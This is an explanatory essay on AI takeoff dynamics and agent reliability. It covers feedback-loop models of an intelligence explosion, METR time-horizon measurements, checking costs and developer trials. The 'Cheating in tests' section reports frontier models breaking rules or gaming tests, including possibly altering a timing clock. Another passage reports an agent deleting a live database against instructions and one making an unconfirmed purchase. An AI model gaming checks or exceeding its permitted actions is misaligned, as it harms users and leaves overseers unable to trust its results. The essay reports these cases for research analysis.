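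But training runs can't keep getting shorter forever. In the simple formula with r = 1.2, if the first doubling takes a month, the twentieth takes about three days, the fortieth takes about eight hours, and infinitely many doublings take a little over nine months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, also for Forethought, proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each turn of the loop shrinks quickly towards zero, no matter how much AI improves on each turn. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time will shrink this way. If the loop has a minimum length, one plausible result is that growth accelerates for a while and then continues at a high but steady rate.

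This is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence in hours or days. It matters less for a takeoff lasting a year. Ord notes that AI that made research ten times faster would still produce a decade of progress in a year, even with no further acceleration.

### Ideas get harder to find

In fields from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research effort. The parameter r already includes this effect, which rules out an explosion only if ideas get harder to find so quickly that r falls below 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more work than the last, but progress still accelerates because the AI workforce doubles.

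At some point r must fall below 1, since there is a limit to what any program can do on a given set of chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at that limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. In their central case, progress therefore slows for most of those doublings, although the slowdown starts from a very high speed. They admit that r might fall much sooner, or hardly fall until software is close to its limit.

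Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an explosion could stop. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that step to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other step. They expect AI to help most where testing a change takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. It should help less with the basic design of models, where testing an idea properly takes many more.

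### How strong is the loop today?

The Forethought papers describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the feedback loop while people still do part of it. They multiply three numbers:

strength = r × gain in research productivity per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms

Progress can accelerate without more chips or staff if the strength of the feedback is above 1. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources that companies put into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, and take the third number to be 6.5, which means a 10% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 points. The strength reaches 1 if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is 0.15. Engineers'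 reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, which gives a strength of about 0.6.

At 0.6, a 10% improvement from outside the loop leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. The loop considerably amplifies outside improvements, but progress slows to a halt without new ones.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale, so a 10% improvement would grow to no more than about 13%. Naam still expects very rapid AI progress, and he expects AI to do research on its own at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

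Neither estimate is very reliable. Cunningham and colleagues mention another measurement in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, that would raise the loop's strength from 0.6 to about 1.2, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort has therefore probably grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would make r lower.

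They are more confident that the loop is getting stronger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has also estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed over the past year, mostly because of AI (reported in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

The loop should also get stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Once AI does all of it, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research workforce, and the condition for an explosion becomes r > 1 again, unless experiments slow the research down. A weak loop today is therefore evidence that an explosion hasn't started, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

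Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because companies can spend what they earn from better AI on more chips and data. Davidson and three co-authors published a general theory in July 2026 that includes these economic loops. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the economic loops add to the software loop, so the total could pass 1 even if software alone did not. But buying and installing chips takes time, so an explosion of this kind would probably be slower.

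### What the models assume about reliability

Both Forethought papers on software explosions begin with AI that can already do all AI research, so they assume it is reliable. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or consider legal risks. Their 60% is therefore the chance of rapid progress if AI can do all AI research and nobody pauses it for these reasons. As in the 2023 model, unreliability might only delay the start of that progress.

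Naam doubts that this point is near and cites OpenAI's own data. Of the research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models completed 86% without human help. To do research alone, a model would have to complete many such tasks in a row, and the steps that people still had to do or check would limit the overall speed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models people doing some of the research tasks at first, with their share shrinking as AI improves, rather than assuming full automation. If that share halves each time AI becomes four times better, AI would have to become 16 times better to reduce it from 40% of tasks to 10%. Tasks that AI can usually do, but that nobody trusts it to do alone, would in practice stay in the human share. Unreliability could therefore weaken the feedback loop for a long time before full automation.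 The model does not consider whether a shortage of chips for experiments could stop an intelligence explosion.

Errors would also matter after full automation. Eth and Davidson argue that automated researchers would cope with the shortage of chips partly by removing bugs before running an experiment, choosing the most promising ideas and stopping failed runs early. This takes good judgement, and automated researchers that often made mistakes without noticing them would waste computing power, the one resource the company couldn't increase.

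AI might not need to be reliable at everything to improve its own software. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the narrow abilities that improve algorithms and the broad abilities that most other work requires. There is an easy, clear test of whether a change makes a program run faster, so AI can try many changes and keep the ones that work, even if most fail. Few jobs have a test like that. Algorithms could therefore improve explosively while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy grew much more slowly. So failures at everyday errands are weaker evidence against a software explosion than they first appear, because a model that can't reliably book a flight might still be very good at finding faster ways to train its successor.

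## How errors compound and what checking costs

The simplest way to estimate how errors limit the work a model can do is to treat a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 20 steps succeeds 82% of the time and a chain of 100 succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the chain of 100 succeeds 90% of the time.

This arithmetic leaves out error correction. Alexander Barry, in a statistical note for METR (2026), mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. They still finish projects with thousands of steps because they notice and fix most of their mistakes, and only uncaught errors compound.

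### A constant failure rate

METR usually measures an AI agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person takes, not how long the agent runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of their results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so its success rate decays like a radioactive element:

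success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The formula also gives the horizon at any higher success rate, and how long that horizon will take to reach the length of today's 50% horizon. Ord assumed that horizons double every seven months. METR (2026) later estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months.

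| Success rate required | Horizon, relative to the 50% horizon | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 4.3 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 19 months | 12 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |

Beyond 99% reliability, each extra nine in Karpathy's "march of nines" takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. If AI research sped up until horizons doubled every month, another nine would take a little over three months.

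### Why Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of the formula

If a model's failure rate were constant, its 50% horizon would be about three times as long as its 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The 50% horizon was thus almost eleven times as long as the 80% horizon. The gap was smaller for earlier models, but still larger than a constant failure rate predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

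In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton used a more flexible curve:

success rate = 0.5^((task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and declines when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. A horizon of 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48, yet the estimate for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other agents. Ord wrote that this puzzled him.

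A declining failure rate might mean that agents become more dependable as a task goes on. But it could also appear if every task had a constant failure rate and some tasks were harder than others, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 20 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate is 50% at 87 minutes. With a single constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, but with this mixture it is 14, because failures on the harder half lower the average early.

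There is good evidence for such a mixture. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish a mixture from a failure rate that really declines. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish them. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

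Using this extra information, Zhao found no sign that failure rates decline within a task. For the five most capable models in METR's older dataset, the results even suggest that the rate rises, as it would if early errors caused later ones. But the results could equally mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. Both interpretations rely on assumptions that can't be tested with this data.

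Part of the shortfall may also come from the measurement. METR fits a curve with only two parameters, so a few odd failures on very short tasks flatten the whole curve. When Barry changed the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The 27-minute estimate lies in that range, where a small change in success rate can change the estimated horizon a lot.

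The 50% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At the bottom of that interval, a constant rate predicts 35 minutes, which isn't far from 27.

The evidence constrains the 99% horizon even less. Ord reports that Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ twentyfold. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring this horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at every length, almost none of them faulty.

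### When an unreliable worker saves time

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and a model succeeds at it 70% of the time. The person spends 10 minutes writing instructions, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model has failed. The expected time is:

instructions + checking + chance of failure × time by hand

If checking takes 30 minutes, the expected total is 10 + 30 + 0.3 × 240 = 112 minutes, less than half of the four hours the task takes without the model. If checking takes three hours, the total is 262 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the model. The model saves time only if writing the instructions and checking the output together take less than 168 minutes, or 70% of four hours.

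A better model helps little when checking is slow. If checking takes three hours, raising the success rate from 70% to 99% still leaves 192 minutes of work. If checking takes half an hour, the same improvement reduces the total to 42 minutes, but even a perfect model would need at least 40.

The next big saving comes when the person stops checking. At a 99% success rate, the half-hour check is worth doing only if an undetected failure would do damage equivalent to more than about 54 hours of work. At 99.9%, the threshold is about 500 hours. People could stop checking marketing emails quite early, but errors in a drug dose or a bridge design do so much damage that the success rate would have to be far above 99.9% before checking could stop.

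People can also check more often. If the failure rate is constant, a model that completes 70% of four-hour tasks would complete 91% of one-hour tasks. If the person divides the work into four parts, and instructing and checking take a quarter as long for each, the expected total falls from 112 minutes to about 60, because each failure loses one hour of work instead of four. Some work is harder to divide this way, since a mistake in the plan may become visible only at the end.

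The example assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt is worthless. Real checks miss some failures, which makes the model less useful than the formula implies, but people can often repair a bad draft, which makes it more useful. Kwa adds that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if people step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

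### Trying again

Failures matter much less when a computer can check the answer. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts, since the chance of eight failures is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. An automatic test picks out a successful attempt, so nobody has to read the others, though eight attempts take eight times as much computing as one.

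However, attempts at the same task are often far from independent. Suppose a model always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time, roughly as METR found for GPT-5. Its average success rate is 50%. If eight attempts at a task were independent, at least one would succeed 99.6% of the time. Here, at least one succeeds only 67% of the time, because extra attempts don't help on the tasks the model never solves. Trying a different model or giving the same one a hint may work better than another attempt.

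The test also has to reject wrong answers reliably. If it passes 5% of failed attempts, then about 10% of the answers it accepts from this model, which succeeds on 30% of attempts, will be wrong. For a model that succeeds on only 1% of attempts, 83% will be wrong. Models sometimes satisfy a scoring program without doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand, which means checking still takes some human work.

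A program can run eight versions of a piece of code and keep one, but some actions allow only one attempt, such as sending a contract to a client.

### Weak links and the human share

Companies also do their work in chains of steps. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so excellent work on one step can't make up for a bad failure on another.

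Careful organisations have a reason to adopt unreliable AI late, because an unreliable step loses them more when their other steps are reliable. Suppose a ten-step project is worth $1 million if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise, and an AI that succeeds 90% of the time replaces a person who succeeds 99% of the time on one step. If the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, the replacement reduces the project's expected value by about $82,000. If they each succeed only 80% of the time, the reduction is about $12,000, because the project would probably have failed anyway.

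Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the idea to growth in *AI and Our Economic Future*. He points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculations to do. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of the weak links. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the assumption that weak links limit growth. Its example is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), whose model suggests that output might be only 4% higher by 2040.

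The steps that people still do also limit how much AI can speed up the work. If people do a share h of the original work at their old speed, and AI does the rest s times faster, the total speed-up is 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s).

| Share of work left to people | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
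| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do 20% of the work, the speed-up can't exceed fivefold, and checking counts as human work. In the four-hour example, instructions and checking take 40 minutes, a sixth of the original time, so the speed-up can't exceed sixfold.

The ceiling is a serious objection to forecasts that multiply research speed by the number of AI workers. It is a weaker objection to a fast takeoff, because even a fivefold speed-up would fit five years of research into one. The ceiling also doubles each time the human share of the work halves, whether from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

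### Why AI research may differ from other work

In ordinary office work, a person usually has to read the result to judge its quality. Much of the work also depends on earlier conversations and habits that nobody has written down. Kwa reported in January 2026 that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models misread the screen. But most office mistakes are easy to fix, so a model that fails fairly often can still save time. People will probably do the same jobs perhaps twice as fast, while still reading what the model produces.

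Fewer errors are acceptable in safety-critical work, and part of the difficulty is showing that a system is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a hospital would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row, on cases as varied as those the system will handle. Each new version of the model could require another 3,000. A model might therefore be reliable enough for years before anyone had good grounds to stop checking it.

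The easily tested parts of AI research that Cunningham and colleagues describe are far more tolerant of failure. One bad step can ruin a chain of steps, but researchers searching for a better algorithm can discard the failed attempts and keep the best one. An unreliable model therefore makes the search more expensive by requiring more attempts, and an AI company can choose to pay for them.

Quick tests cover only part of AI research. Unnoticed bugs still waste scarce computing power, and researchers have no quick test for which problems are worth working on. METR rated its original tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. The longer ones averaged 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. In METR's latest results, models still do worse at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom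 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

At OpenAI's 86% success rate on short research tasks, an agent would complete ten in a row without help only 22% of the time, if failures were independent. But a failure needn't end the project if a researcher can step in for five minutes and fix it. How much these interruptions slow research depends on how long each one takes and whether one person can supervise many agents at once.

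## Controlled tests and trials of how dependable AI work is

If unreliability is a lasting limit on AI, models should become dependable much more slowly than they become capable. Researchers can check this by having successive models attempt the same tasks several times. METR has the longest such record, because it has applied much the same method to models released since 2019.

### How METR measures a time horizon

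In early 2025, language models couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that they often had the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled more with putting long sequences of steps together. METR therefore ranked tasks by how long people take to do them.

METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the task, and it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each task has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate:

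success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^b)

The exponent b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if b is 1, but only 24 minutes if b is 0.6. When b stays the same from one model to the next, both horizons grow at the same rate, so reliability improves as fast as capability. When b falls, models are learning to do longer tasks some of the time without a matching gain in dependability on shorter ones.

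### The trend at 50% and at 80%

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The horizon rose to four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The 80% horizon has grown less smoothly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder gives METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

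| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours or more | about 4 hours |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. Within months of the end of 2025, the 80% horizon had grown about ninefold and the 50% horizon a little more than threefold. The comparison is rough, because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Still, reliability seems to have fallen behind capability for most of a year and then caught up.

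One reader of tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* projection of four hours by the end of 2025. The reader couldn't see how any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold that year. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months later. A short plateau in reliability is therefore weak evidence that the plateau will last.

METR finds that the trends in 50% and 80% horizons are very similar over the whole record, and it expects, by extrapolation, that horizons at higher success rates will follow them.

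The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. When some commentators worried that Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks on its release, Marcus replied that there was plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and even more at 95%. He is right that reliability is still limited. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. His objection applies less to the trend, because the 80% horizon does measure reliability, though not to a very demanding standard, and it has risen fast.

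Marcus also argues that much of the recent progress probably came from tools around the model, such as programs that run and verify its code. This matters much less for takeoff than for whether language models can reason dependably on their own, because a company can use the whole system, and an error that a tool catches does no harm.

### Where the measurements become uncertain

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little to bound METR's 12-hour estimate, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be partly statistical noise.

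Small samples were a problem in the original collection too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of zero on tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its models' horizons considerably by training them on such contests, without making them better at other work. When METR re-estimated 14 models with more tasks in January 2026, most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. This reduces the concern about random error, but it doesn't rule out that companies have trained their models on similar tasks.

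The human times are also uncertain. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and some tasks have only an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

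The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that changes all task lengths by the same factor doesn't affect it. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the growth rate. For example, if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, it would underestimate how long those tasks take most professionals, and therefore how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

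METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, which ordinary work often lacks. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time, by some estimates as little as a tenth. These differences probably explain part of the gap Naam finds between METR's tasks, where the 80% horizon is four hours, and the companies' own research work, where it is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

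### Judgement and open-ended research

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks that were more open-ended than the old ones, and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Models were still improving exponentially on some abilities.

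Models did worse where the work required judgement. In one test, they had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's own researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

These results are more relevant to a takeoff than the coding scores are. They show that models are behind people at this kind of judgement, but the tests are too new to show much about how fast models are catching up.

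Some evidence suggests that progress has been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so companies can use them for training. It finds no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models had no access to outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data on that test from before the possible acceleration, so it could have missed a change.

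METR has also tested open-ended research by comparing costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took the volunteers about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

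Six AI models then tried to improve on an already fast version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. METR calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which hiring a person and running the AI would produce the same improvement, and below which the AI would produce more.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. Careful checking showed that their apparent improvements were random variation in the training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought around 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

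The models went from contributing nothing to making a small but real contribution in about a year. The false improvements also show why checking is hard to avoid in research. If nobody had repeated the measurements, the older models' results would have looked like progress, and later work might have built on them. But the human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so a high failure rate isn't in itself a reason to keep AI out of research.

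### The Princeton reliability study

Time horizons measure reliability only through average success rates. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured it more directly. They divided reliability into four parts and tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve metrics across those parts.

| Part of reliability | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
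| Robustness | How much of its normal success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, and how serious the violations are |

The two tests of confidence can give very different results. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence. Its confidence is accurate on average, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. An agent with the same success rate that reported high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong would be much more useful, because people could focus on checking the low-confidence answers.

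Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, but leave out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its severity, so an agent that commits minor violations in 8% of tasks can score the same as one that commits the most serious ones in 2%. For comparison, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

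The overall reliability score hardly improved over 24 months of model releases, even though success rates rose considerably. Models from different companies had similar scores, which suggests the problem was industry-wide. Consistency and predictability seemed to need the most work.

This study is the best direct evidence that reliability lags behind capability, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit, for two reasons. The models it tested are all older than those of late 2026, so it can't show how the newest ones perform. Its consistency measure can also fall when a model gets better. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest. Its outcome consistency is 1, the highest possible score. If a new version still always succeeds at the first half and now succeeds half the time at the second, its success rate rises from 50% to 75% but its consistency falls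 to 0.5. A user who already avoided the second half is no worse off. As long as models keep learning harder tasks, there will always be some that they can do only sometimes.

The predictability score, by contrast, usually rises with the success rate. It is based on the squared difference between an agent's confidence and the actual result. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76, and one that does the same at 90% scores 0.91, though neither can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Because a higher success rate alone tends to raise this score, the small gains in overall reliability are more worrying than they first appear.

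Rabanser and colleagues connect their results to failures in actual use. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These cases show that serious failures happen, but not how often, since nobody counts the tasks that go well. The researchers also cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people worldwide, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

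### Cheating in tests

Models sometimes cheat, either by passing a test without doing the task or by using methods that the instructions forbid. An agent that did this in unsupervised work could cause harm that nobody had authorised. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Its cybersecurity tests set clear rules and required models to find hidden text by breaking into a simulated computer system. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules or took shortcuts at least sometimes, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At that rate, an agent given ten such tasks would have a 78% chance of cheating on at least one, assuming the risk is the same and independent for each task.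 The risk in ordinary office work could be quite different, because it probably depends a lot on whether a task offers a shortcut.

Cheating by AI agents weakens the case for replacing human checks with automatic ones. A program that tests whether code runs faster will catch most honest mistakes, but it may miss an agent that has altered the clock used to time the code.

### Trials with software developers

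A randomised trial can measure whether people get more done with an AI agent, including the time they spend writing instructions and checking and repairing its work, whereas benchmarks measure what an agent does alone. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

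The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised many people because the same kinds of models were doing well on coding benchmarks. But the developers already knew their projects, while METR's time horizons compare agents with people who are new to the code. Suppose a bug would take a newcomer two hours to fix and the project's own maintainer 20 minutes. If the maintainer needs 24 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work, the fix takes her 20% longer with the agent, even when it succeeds.

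METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. Together they did more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
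| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A change of −18% means a developer could do about 22% more tasks in the same time. The estimates suggest an improvement since early 2025, but the interval for returning developers slightly overlaps the one from the first trial. Both of the later intervals also include zero, so on these numbers alone, AI might have saved a good deal of time or none.

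METR thinks the true benefit of AI was probably larger than the estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining to take part.

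Withholding even a few such tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI shortens four-fifths of them by 4% and the rest by 80%. The overall time saving is about 19%, but if the developer withholds all the tasks in the second group, the measured saving is only 4%. METR cautions that these effects seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, so they don't justify assuming an enormous hidden benefit.

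Other problems make the results harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when METR told them not to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Some wrote better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other, and completion times don't reflect that difference in quality. Developers' own estimates of the time they save aren't a good substitute, because METR found in its first trial that they can be quite unreliable.

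Both trials tested AI as an assistant to developers, so they give only indirect evidence about how well it works alone. The first shows that failures and checking can cancel out the benefit of a capable model, though not that they always will, and its models are now more than a year and a half old. Even a large time saving in a later trial wouldn't show that the agent could work unsupervised, because the developers remained responsible for every change to their projects.

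METR has considered several new study designs. It could pay developers more to take part in short, intensive experiments, which should reduce the number who refuse to work without AI. It could set the tasks itself so that developers can't withhold any, but then they would no longer be doing their own work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would prevent developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join.

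Measuring unsupervised work would require a different comparison, in which developers accept some of an agent's changes without reading them, review the others as usual, and then track how much lost time and damage the undetected errors cause over the following months.

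## Measurements from inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies give agents real work every day. If the agents' errors waste more time than the agents save, the companies' models should be improving no faster than before the companies used agents. In 2026, Anthropic opened its records to METR, which studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them.

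Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they used to, but OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, code and spending on agents. They relied on the company's records and didn't try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

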